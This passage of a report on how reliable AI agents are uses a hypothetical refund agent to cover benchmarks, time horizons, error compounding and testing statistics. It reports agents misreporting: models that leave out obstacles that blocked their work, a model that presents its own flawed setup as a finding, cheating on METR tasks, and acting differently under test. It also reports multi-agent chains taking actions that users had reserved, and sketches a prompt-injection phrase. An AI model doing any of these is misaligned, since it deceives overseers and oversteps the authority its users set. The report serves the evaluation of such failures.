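The claim that reliability "lags" behind accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the two have different scales. Robustness was already close to its maximum for many older models, so it had little room to rise as fast as accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that slower progress isn't necessarily slow, and that a straight line through their early data would reach 100% reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will follow a straight line, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They think unpredictable errors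 would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work at an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. For the refund agent, that range runs from two mistakes a day to one every 50 days. They didn't think agents were on track to reach that level, but their data covered only models released up to January 2026.

### How far the results carry

The τ-bench results rest on only 26 airline tasks, so each task accounts for nearly 4% of an agent's success rate. Running each task five times gives only 130 runs, far too few to reliably reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 cases. Accuracy, predictability and safety looked better on these 26 sound tasks than on the original 50, because a wrong answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could find the answers, for example through copies online, and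 blocked three such routes before publishing the final results.

Rabanser and colleagues used a single agent design per benchmark, and they acknowledge that other designs could give quite different results. A review of an early draft on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, makes the stronger criticism that the study holds retries, fallbacks and points where a person steps in fixed, although these are the main ways firms improve reliability. The scores therefore measure how a model behaves inside fairly plain software, and a retailer with a well-designed payment system around the same model could get better results.

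The reviewer also questions the use of one AI system to judge the harm done by another, since nobody has established how reliable the judge is. This weakness mainly affects the safety scores. τ-bench determines success by comparing databases, so a poor judge can't distort its consistency and robustness results. The reviewer has a similar worry about asking agents to rate themselves. Rabanser and colleagues reply that self-rating is the only practical method for firms using leading models through standard interfaces, because they can't inspect the model's internal state and separate judges add cost and delay.

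Other choices may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in service. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where the model allowed it, but firms often leave it on. They also excluded attacks, although a refund agent will deal with customers who lie. And they linked their metrics to known production failures only after those failures had happened, so it is unclear how well a score predicts failures in service.

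### Newer models

The dashboard has no models from the second half of 2026. Tests of newer models mostly report success rates, but one set of repeated runs is encouraging. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. With three runs per task, it must have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time, so its outcome consistency is between 0.92 and 0.96. That is higher than the consistency of any agent on the dashboard, although results have less chance to differ across three runs than across five, and programming tasks tend to be well defined.

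Office work looks harder for agents. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks them by how they change the data of small simulated companies, not by what they say they did. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on human resources tasks with 43%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. These projects include architecture and video editing, so the result is weak evidence about handling refunds, but the increase shows how fast results can change.

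An older test comes closer to the retailer's work. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) tested models on 150 tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts, and the best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of them. Weaker models put the wrong values into tools, while stronger ones mostly failed at common sense. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It did not flag a message from a parent whose son had ordered something without permission and who wanted a refund now that the package had arrived. The model had all the facts but missed that a refund on a delivered package means a return. Newer models would probably handle this example, but it shows the kind of small inference that a refund policy rarely spells out.

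Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its staff, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. It stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

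In Hong's November trial, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a firm that chose between them on benchmarks alone would have missed a 17-point difference. Neither met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about letting a model check its own work.

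The trial doesn't measure consistency, and research and design work involves more judgement than most refunds do. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Agents may become good enough for one narrow task long before they can do the whole job.

### Unreported obstacles

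When an agent can't finish its work, its owner needs to know. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports mixed results from November 2026. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, so a firm that builds its own agent on the same models may need to write and test similar instructions.

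In the kettle case, the carrier's delivery record might fail to load. If the agent pays anyway and reports "refund issued for damaged item", it has written nothing false, but a clerk who reads the report will assume that the agent checked the delivery. A low confidence rating might have warned the clerk, if the agent gave one. The log of tool calls is safer to check because it shows the failed lookup whether or not the agent mentions it. Ordinary software can also hold any payment that lacks a delivery record.

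## How do small error rates add up over many actions?

The refund agent takes ten actions per case, so each case gives it ten chances to go wrong. If an action fails with probability p, and failures are independent of each other, the chance that n actions all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 10, this comes to 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990. About 1% of cases, or 20 of the day's 2,000, contain an error. At an error rate of 1% per action, the agent would get 191 cases a day wrong. If the retailer wants no more than one failed case in 1,000, each action has to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

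When errors are rare, the share of failed cases is close to the number of actions per case times the error rate per action (n × p), so doubling the number of actions roughly doubles the failures. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent has about a 90% chance of completing 100 actions without an error, and only an even chance of completing 693.

The formula assumes that every action is equally risky, that every error is permanent, and that one error does not make another more likely. Real agents violate all three assumptions, sometimes in ways that benefit the firm.

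### Task length and the constant-hazard model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long an agent can run unattended. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour problems is also not a 1,000-hour task. The retailer's day is therefore 2,000 ten-minute tasks rather than one long task, and a failure in one case doesn't by itself cause the next to fail.

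Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and an agent with even odds on a one-day task has a 25% chance on a two-day task. The task length that it completes with probability q is

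50% horizon × ln(q) / ln(0.5).

An agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 3 hours 13 minutes, 90% of 91-minute tasks and 99% of nine-minute tasks. For 99.9% success, the task length falls to 1/693 of the horizon, or 52 seconds. The number 693 appears again because the model uses the compounding formula with minutes in place of actions.

If the refund agent's horizon for refund work were ten hours, it would fail 1.15% of ten-minute cases, or 23 a day. To fail only one in 1,000, it would need a horizon of about 115 hours, nearly three working weeks. Ord estimated that, if horizons doubled every seven months, agents would reach 99.9% success on tasks of a given length about six years after they reached 50%. Horizons have since grown faster, and at the more recent doubling time of 129 days, the wait would be a little over three years.

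### What the measurements show

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
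| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The margins of error are wide. For Mythos Preview, the 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours at 50% success and from 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the figures for how long people take are more often guesses when the tasks are long.

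In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means they succeed on half of 40-hour tasks, and the risk of failure is the same in each minute of work, they would reach 99.9% reliability only on tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes or less.

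Two further problems make the figures hard to apply to operations. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, so its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. A firm that counts rule-breaking as failure should use the lower figure. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

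If the hazard were constant, the ratio between the two horizons would be 3.1. All six ratios in the table are larger, and METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found ratios of four to six. Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in 2026 that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

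For a given 50% horizon, a declining hazard means more failures on short tasks. Zhao cites fits of the Weibull, a more flexible curve whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and lower for a declining one. The fitted values for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. With those values, the 52 seconds falls to between 25 seconds and less than one second. Nobody has tested agents at that level of reliability. METR doesn't report even a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 52 seconds is best read as an indication of scale.

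Zhao argues that these curves can't show how risk changes within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of 100 hours, average success is 75% on one-hour tasks, 52% on four-hour tasks and 47% on eight-hour tasks. The curve flattens as if the agent became safer with time, even though the hazard within each task stays constant.

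Tasks do seem to differ in this way. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. For tasks about as long as a refund, length also matters less than a constant hazard implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder than two-minute ones. Under a constant hazard, a reliable agent would fail about 15 times as often on the 30-minute tasks.

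Steps can also become harder because they belong to a longer task. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested, and accuracy on the same first steps fell each time. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. So the retailer has to test whole cases, because it can't trust the formula to predict them from p measured on single actions.

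### How recovery changes the result

An error does no lasting harm if a person or system catches and reverses it in time. If this happens to a share r of errors, the effective error rate is p × (1 − r). With r = 90%, the refund agent's effective rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per action, and its failed cases fall from 20 a day to 2. A model that made a tenth as many errors would achieve the same reduction.

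METR scores the finished task, so its time horizons already account for agents fixing their own mistakes. A retailer that starts from one of these figures should count only the additional mistakes that its own checks and staff correct.

People's success rates fall more slowly than AI agents' as tasks get longer, and Ord suggests this may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have halved eight times by 12 hours, to 0.4% (Ord's paper gives 6%). However, a mixture of stronger and weaker testers could produce the same pattern.

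METR's 2025 paper found that newer models adapted to their mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat them, but that even the newer models struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback. If the refund agent enters a malformed order number, the tool returns an error and the agent can try again. But if it picks the wrong one of two kettle orders, every tool reports success, so the agent gets no sign that it made a mistake.

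Better handling of visible errors can't bring the failure rate below the rate of these silent errors. Suppose a quarter of the retailer's 20 daily errors are silent and it reverses 90% of the rest. That leaves 5 silent failures and 1.5 visible ones, or 6.5 a day. The retailer would record 15 errors and a 90% recovery rate, but the true recovery rate would be 67.5%.

By the time someone notices an error, it may be impossible to reverse, as with an email sent to the wrong customer. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how long a firm takes to detect and repair failures, how often its rollbacks work, and what share of unsafe actions it stops before they have an outside effect.

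### Checks that fail together

A second checker catches far fewer extra errors if it tends to miss the same ones as the first. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but they may miss nearly 10% if they overlook the same errors. Of the refund agent's 20 daily errors, one would escape every five days in the first case and nearly two every day in the second.

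Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested how much agents' failures overlap. They ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. One agent handed its work to a second, and ordinary code scored both. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, a fairly small model, and failed 38% to 39% of tasks. The second used the same model, a smaller Mistral model, or a Google model.

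| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both would fail if independent | Both failed | Both failed, as a share of tasks with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same company | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| Different model, different company | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

When both agents used the same model, the second failed on 92% of the tasks that the first one failed. Using two different models weakened the link between their failures, but most of it remained. Using models from different companies made no reliable further difference. Models from the same company appear to do better in the last column only because that company's smaller model failed so often on its own.

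In a handoff, the first agent's bad output could have caused the second one's failure. But failures also overlapped in arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some of the overlap probably comes from tasks that are hard for any small model.

The experiment is better evidence against assuming that agents fail independently than a guide to exact error rates. It measured whether two agents fail on the same task, which differs slightly from whether one notices the other's mistake. The models were also much weaker than today's best. When Grok 4.5 took the first role, it failed only 1.7% of tasks, but the second agent also failed all 33 of those tasks.

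Multiplying miss rates is too optimistic for checkers that share blind spots, but overlapping failures have the opposite effect on a chain of steps that must all succeed. When errors cluster, the chain succeeds more often than multiplying the steps' success rates would suggest. The two same-model agents both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, compared with 38.1% if their failures had been independent. The refund agent's ten actions also form such a chain. If each action fails 0.1% of the time and the errors fall in the same few cases, as few as 2 cases a day would fail. The average can't exceed 20, however the errors cluster.

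Errors can also cluster in time. If the refund agent's failures were independent and averaged 20 a day, a day with more than 40 would be extremely rare. But an agent that failed all 2,000 cases on one day in 100, and none on the other days, would have the same average. A model update could cause a similar cluster by making the agent count the refund period from the order date instead of the delivery date. The agent would then wrongly reject every claim made between the two deadlines.

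### Handoffs between agents

Firms increasingly divide work among several agents, and each handoff can lose information even if no agent makes a mistake. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives the example of a service centre that can handle 11 of its 12 appointments and needs an outside provider for the last. A specialist agent could report whether one particular provider is free, or whether any provider is free. Both reports are short and accurate, but the second doesn't identify a provider to book.

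In an experiment with eight scheduling problems, a planning agent that saw only such reports got five right, as did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer that could open the original records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 more records per problem. The planner and the first reviewer had already made the best possible use of the reports, so further reasoning could not have helped them. Eight problems are too few to estimate a rate, but the mechanism is clear and also applies to silent errors. For example, a reviewer who reads only "refund issued for cracked kettle" can't find out that the account holds two kettle orders.

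Limits on an agent's authority can also be lost when one agent passes work to another. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions. In one task, the agents were to check and prepare a batch of supplier payments but issue nothing without approval. They had the tools to prepare and issue the payments, and no attacker was involved. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. When a supervisor agent passed the work to others, the rate was 2.7%. It rose to 11.7% with two levels of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The completion rate also rose, from 93.9% with one level to 98.6% with three, so a firm that tracked only completion would have seen an improvement.

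More than 70% of the lost limits went missing at the first handoff, however many levels there were, whereas the compounding formula would suggest that each handoff loses a similar share. Xu and colleagues think that deeper hierarchies mainly create more opportunities to break a limit that has already been lost, but they can't separate the effect of depth from that of extra handoffs and tool calls. The number of agents alone doesn't explain the reserved actions, because groups of eight agents without a supervisor took them in at most 0.8% of tasks.

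Mixing models made the problem worse. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano each took reserved actions in 1% of tasks or fewer when working alone, but the average was 24.9% when Sol supervised Nano workers, an arrangement firms might choose to save money. Testing either model alone would not have revealed this. Sol often left out the limit when it restated the task, and Nano was more likely than Sol to take the reserved action when the limit was missing.

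Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The better one kept the user's original request outside the chain and compared every proposed action with it. This reduced reserved actions in every combination of models but lowered completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. At the retailer, a supervisor agent might pass on "refund this order" and omit the instruction to leave anything above $500 to a clerk. A check against the original instruction would still stop a payment above that limit.

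## How much evidence would show that an agent meets an industrial target?

With checks like these in place, the retailer might believe that its refund agent makes at most one serious error per million actions, such as paying the wrong person or disclosing a customer's address. At 20,000 actions a day, that is one serious error every 50 days. A first week without one is weak evidence, because an agent with three times the target error rate would still have a 66% chance of the same result.

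### The rule of three

The rule starts from the compounding formula, in which the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The retailer wants a run so long that an agent worse than the target would rarely achieve it. By convention, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, so

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

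p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, a firm can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is slightly too cautious when n is small. The exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for early medical trials, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten trials without a failure, the exact limit is 26%, compared with 30% under the rule of three.

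To support a claim of one serious error per million actions, the refund agent needs 3 million clean actions, or 150 days. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the trial takes 230 days. If serious errors occur during the trial, the retailer needs more actions to support the same claim at 95% confidence:

| Serious errors in the trial | Actions needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 150 |
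| 1 | 4.7 million | 237 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 315 |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 388 |

The retailer has to choose a row in advance. If it extends the trial only because an error turned up, the true confidence is a little below 95%. It also has to keep the agent unchanged during the trial, because a fix would require requalifying the agent and, to be cautious, restarting the count from zero.

Good agents often fail this trial too. An agent that averages one serious error per million actions has a 5% chance of getting through 150 days without one, and an agent with a tenth of that error rate still has a 26% chance of making at least one in that time.

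Errors that cluster within cases make the trial longer. In the kettle case, one wrong choice led to three wrong changes. If every failed case contains three serious errors, the target allows only a third as many failed cases, and the retailer needs 450 clean days. If all ten actions in a case go wrong together, the retailer needs 1,500 clean days, or about four years. Counting failed cases instead of failed actions avoids the problem, but the retailer then has to state its target per case.

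The calculation also assumes that the retailer notices every failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists this among the conditions for this kind of statistics. If the retailer notices only half of its serious errors, it needs 300 days without seeing one. If it relies on a reviewer who checks one case in 20, it needs 3,000 days.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

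Ladkin and Littlewood apply the same arithmetic to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. Where the standard limits the rate of failure per hour, showing SIL 1 with 95% confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years for a single system, and each higher level takes ten times as long. Where it limits the probability of failure per demand, even SIL 4, the highest level, takes only 30,000 failure-free demands. A safety function that rarely has to act can therefore be much easier to test than one that runs all the time, as long as engineers can simulate the demands.

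Testing would take impractically long to show that a system meets the strictest targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would only reduce the average wait to 114 years.

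Even when developers fix the faults that testing finds, reaching high reliability takes a lot of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control system that was repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

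Littlewood and Strigini also work out what an observer with no other knowledge should expect after a clean run of length t₀. The chance of a further clean run of length t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 150 days without a failure, the refund agent would have a 50% chance of going another 150 days without one and a 29% chance of getting through the next year without one. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting, at even odds, a billion more.

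The retailer's target is far less strict than these. One serious error in 50 days is about 0.0008 per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. They reserve "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours, and their argument that testing is infeasible applies to those rates. The retailer can test its claim in principle, but the agent and the business would have to stay the same for five months.

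### How many miles would a driverless car need?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

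That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers can take even more miles. If their true death rate is 20% below the human one, the fleet needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, for an 80% chance of demonstrating it. If the rate is only 5% lower, the fleet needs 215 billion miles.

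Frequent failures are much easier to measure. The 275 million miles fall to 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

The same formula can compare the refund agent with the clerks. Suppose clerks get 1% of cases wrong and the agent gets 0.8% wrong. The retailer would need about 12,400 cases, or six days of work, for an 80% chance of showing that the agent is better. If clerks make a serious error in one case in 100,000 and the agent's rate is again 20% lower, the retailer would need 12.4 million cases, or 17 years, for the same chance. A firm can therefore truthfully report after a week that its agent makes fewer errors than its staff, while knowing almost nothing about the agent's serious errors.

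Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, reached a much lower figure, concluding that a fleet typically needs only millions of miles to show that it meets a strict standard for fatal crashes. Sweden was an exception at 1.9 billion miles, because fatal crashes are already so rare there. But a car no safer than the average American driver would have about a 95% chance of covering 5 million miles without a death, so a death-free record of that length is convincing only alongside other evidence.

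### Ways to need less testing

A firm usually has some earlier experience to draw on, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that it should count, but it usually counts for less than people hope. If a supplier's last eight agents all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth will do so is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 90%, assuming it is the same kind of product as the other eight. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must be almost that confident before the test begins.

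Accelerated testing concentrates on the conditions most likely to cause failures. Pan and colleagues distinguish three forms: running more cases per day, feeding the system difficult or corrupted inputs, and making its environment worse, for example by breaking its tools. Suppose one refund case in 1,000 involves duplicate orders, and the retailer will tolerate a wrong-order refund in one case in 100,000. The agent may then mishandle at most 1% of duplicates, and by the rule of three, 300 duplicates handled without error would support the claim that it meets this limit. Ordinary traffic supplies two duplicates a day, so collecting 300 would take 150 days, but a test team could run that many in an afternoon.

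This works only for hazards somebody has thought of, and only if the invented duplicates are as hard as real ones. Mechanical engineers can often overload a part and infer how it will behave under a normal load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so testers have no equivalent load to increase.

Simulation makes it practical to test that many cases. If a simulated refund takes a minute and the retailer runs 1,000 copies of the agent at once, it can complete 300,000 cases in five hours instead of 150 days. Butler and Finelli acknowledged in 1993 that testing may be able to show that a slow system meets even extreme targets, if engineers can test it quickly. They added that someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. At three minutes a case, clerks would need 15,000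 hours to check the simulated refunds. Software could do the checking, but if it misreads the refund policy in the same way as the agent, it will approve the resulting errors. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that cheap computing had shifted the doubt from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and whatever judges the answers can be trusted.

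The most practical response is probably to limit the damage a failure can do, so that the agent itself doesn't need extreme reliability. British nuclear guidance took this approach in the early 1990s. It did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. The retailer could put an action gate in front of the payment tool to block any payment that exceeds the order's price or goes to a card that didn't pay for it. If the gate stops all 3,000 forged bad payments in a test, that is evidence that it misses at most one in 1,000. The agent then needs to propose a bad payment in no more than one action in 1,000, which 3,000 clean actions would show in less than four hours. Together, these limits give at most one bad payment per million actions, with at least 90% confidence that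 both hold.

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the gate and the agent fail independently, which is more plausible when the gate is a few lines of ordinary code than when it is a second language model. The forged payments must also resemble those the agent would propose. The gate covers only errors that a fixed rule can recognise. It can compare two card numbers, but it will not reliably detect another customer's address in an email.

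The safety industries largely don't prove such numbers for software either. IEC 61508 assigns a level to a safety function but, as Ladkin and Littlewood note, doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves the matching failure rate. It recommends development methods instead. The certification guidance for airliner software set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy results. Engineers still disagree about this approach. Some think that probabilities for design faults are self-delusion, while Littlewood and Strigini reply that without them nobody can say which practices work. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them. Relying on development methods instead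 of numbers would help little with agents, because those methods depend on traceable requirements, which a language model lacks.

### Why agents are harder to test than a fixed component

A 150-day trial is long compared with the time an agent's configuration stays unchanged. The retailer edits its prompt every Monday, and a week without a serious error supports only the claim that the agent makes at most one such error in about 47,000 actions.

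Some agents also change even when nobody edits them, because they keep notes from earlier cases, whereas the statistics assume that every trial starts from the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of the Linux operating system, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, so even a restart doesn't produce a fresh trial. A refund agent that keeps notes on last month's customers has the same problem on a larger scale.

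Inputs also change, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong order in 1% of cases with duplicate orders, and before Christmas the share of cases with duplicates rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. These wrong refunds become ten times as common, although nobody has changed the agent. A dependency that nobody knows about can also make failures more common without any change to the agent. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't use GPS signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

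An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a possibility that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners raise in their guidance. A larger trial doesn't correct for this. If the agent checks identity carefully whenever the customer looks invented, even 3 million simulated actions are weak evidence of how it treats real customers. The retailer can reduce the risk by replaying real past cases, with their typos and irrelevant details, and by comparing error rates in tests with those in live work. That comparison can reveal a difference in common errors, but serious errors are too rare for one to show.

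Attackers cause a different problem, because they choose their inputs. A failure rate from ordinary traffic is an average over what ordinary customers happen to write. Suppose one honest message in 10 million contains a phrase that makes the agent treat the message as an instruction from the retailer. The agent would have a 97% chance of completing the 150-day trial without receiving the phrase, but someone who discovers it can send it 100 times in an afternoon. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a similar weakness in conventional software, where a particular combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode and stops it from doing its critical job. The operating records would normally contain no such event, but an insider who knew the combination could trigger it at will.

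The retailer therefore needs separate evidence about attacks, from people who try to break the agent. Their results won't give a failure rate, because there is no stable population of attacks to sample. A cap on payments is more useful here, because it limits the loss whatever the message contains.

### What the disengagement records show about trends

Firms will often want to show that an agent is improving, and this can go wrong even with good data. Pan and colleagues use all 479 disengagements in the two years of California self-driving records to estimate each firm's trend. They model the expected number of events in month t as

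miles driven that month × exp(α + βt).

The slope β is the monthly change in the rate per mile. Waymo's estimate was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, or roughly 40% over two years.

The first estimate of the slope's standard error was 0.011. The slope was almost twice that size, so the improvement looked borderline but real. That standard error comes from a Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently at the modelled rate, so monthly counts scatter around it by a predictable amount. The variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times what the model allows, a condition called overdispersion. Pan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the standard error by √2.03, which gives 0.016. The 95% interval for the two-year change then runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. They conclude that the honest course is to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

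Pony AI and Cruise still showed improvement after the correction. Pony AI's counts were even more scattered, with a variance 2.99 times the expected value, but its rate fell steeply enough to outweigh the scatter. The correction doesn't explain the scatter, which could come from changes of route, changes in the fleet or a few bad months.

The retailer could make the same mistake. Suppose it handles 60,000 cases a month, and wrong-order refunds fall from 60 one month to 40 the next, after a change to the prompt. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on that fall of 20 is just under 20, so the change seems to have worked. If the variance is twice as large, perhaps because errors come in bursts, the margin is about 28 and the improvement may be due to chance.

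Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger. They often depend on a person deciding to take over, so they miss hazards that the driver didn't notice. Pan and colleagues also warn against pooling them with crashes, which are rarer and more severe. Clerks' corrections of a refund agent similarly miss errors that the clerks don't notice, so a falling count could mean that the agent has improved or that the clerks are checking less closely.

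### What a firm has to log

To repeat this analysis for an agent, a firm needs records of the agent's successes as well as its failures. Pan and colleagues list what the log should connect, and the table applies their list to the refund agent.

| Record | Refund agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Every case, tool call and payment, including those that went well | Turns counts into rates |
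| Configuration | Versions of the model, prompt, tools, refund policy and action gate | Keeps evidence about different agents apart |
| Conditions | Language, order value, type of claim, duplicate orders | Shows whether inputs have shifted |
| Path | Records read, permissions checked, actions in order, handoffs, changes to memory | Helps staff find the cause |
| Interventions | Payments that the gate blocked, decisions that clerks changed | Counts errors that did no harm |
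| Outcome | Final effect, severity, time until someone noticed, success of any reversal | Separates serious errors from trivial ones |
| Repairs | Date and content of each corrective change | Allows comparison before and after |

The retailer should define a serious error before it starts counting, or it may be tempted to reclassify awkward cases later. It still needs to sample closed cases, because the log of a silent error looks like the log of a success. Pan and colleagues accept that a firm may need to protect sensitive content, but enough information has to remain for someone to reconstruct the event.

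There seems to be no public collection of field records like this for agents. Sharing logs would shorten the wait. If 100 retailers of the same size ran the same agent and pooled their records, they would reach 3 million actions in a day and a half. But their customers, policies and prompts would differ, so the pooled rate would describe an average retailer, and each firm would still have to find out how much its own operation differs from that average.

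## How can a firm define and enforce what an agent may decide?

A retailer that can't wait five months for evidence about serious errors can still limit the harm its refund agent could do. To set those limits, it has to work out what the agent may decide, which its written refund policy only partly covers.

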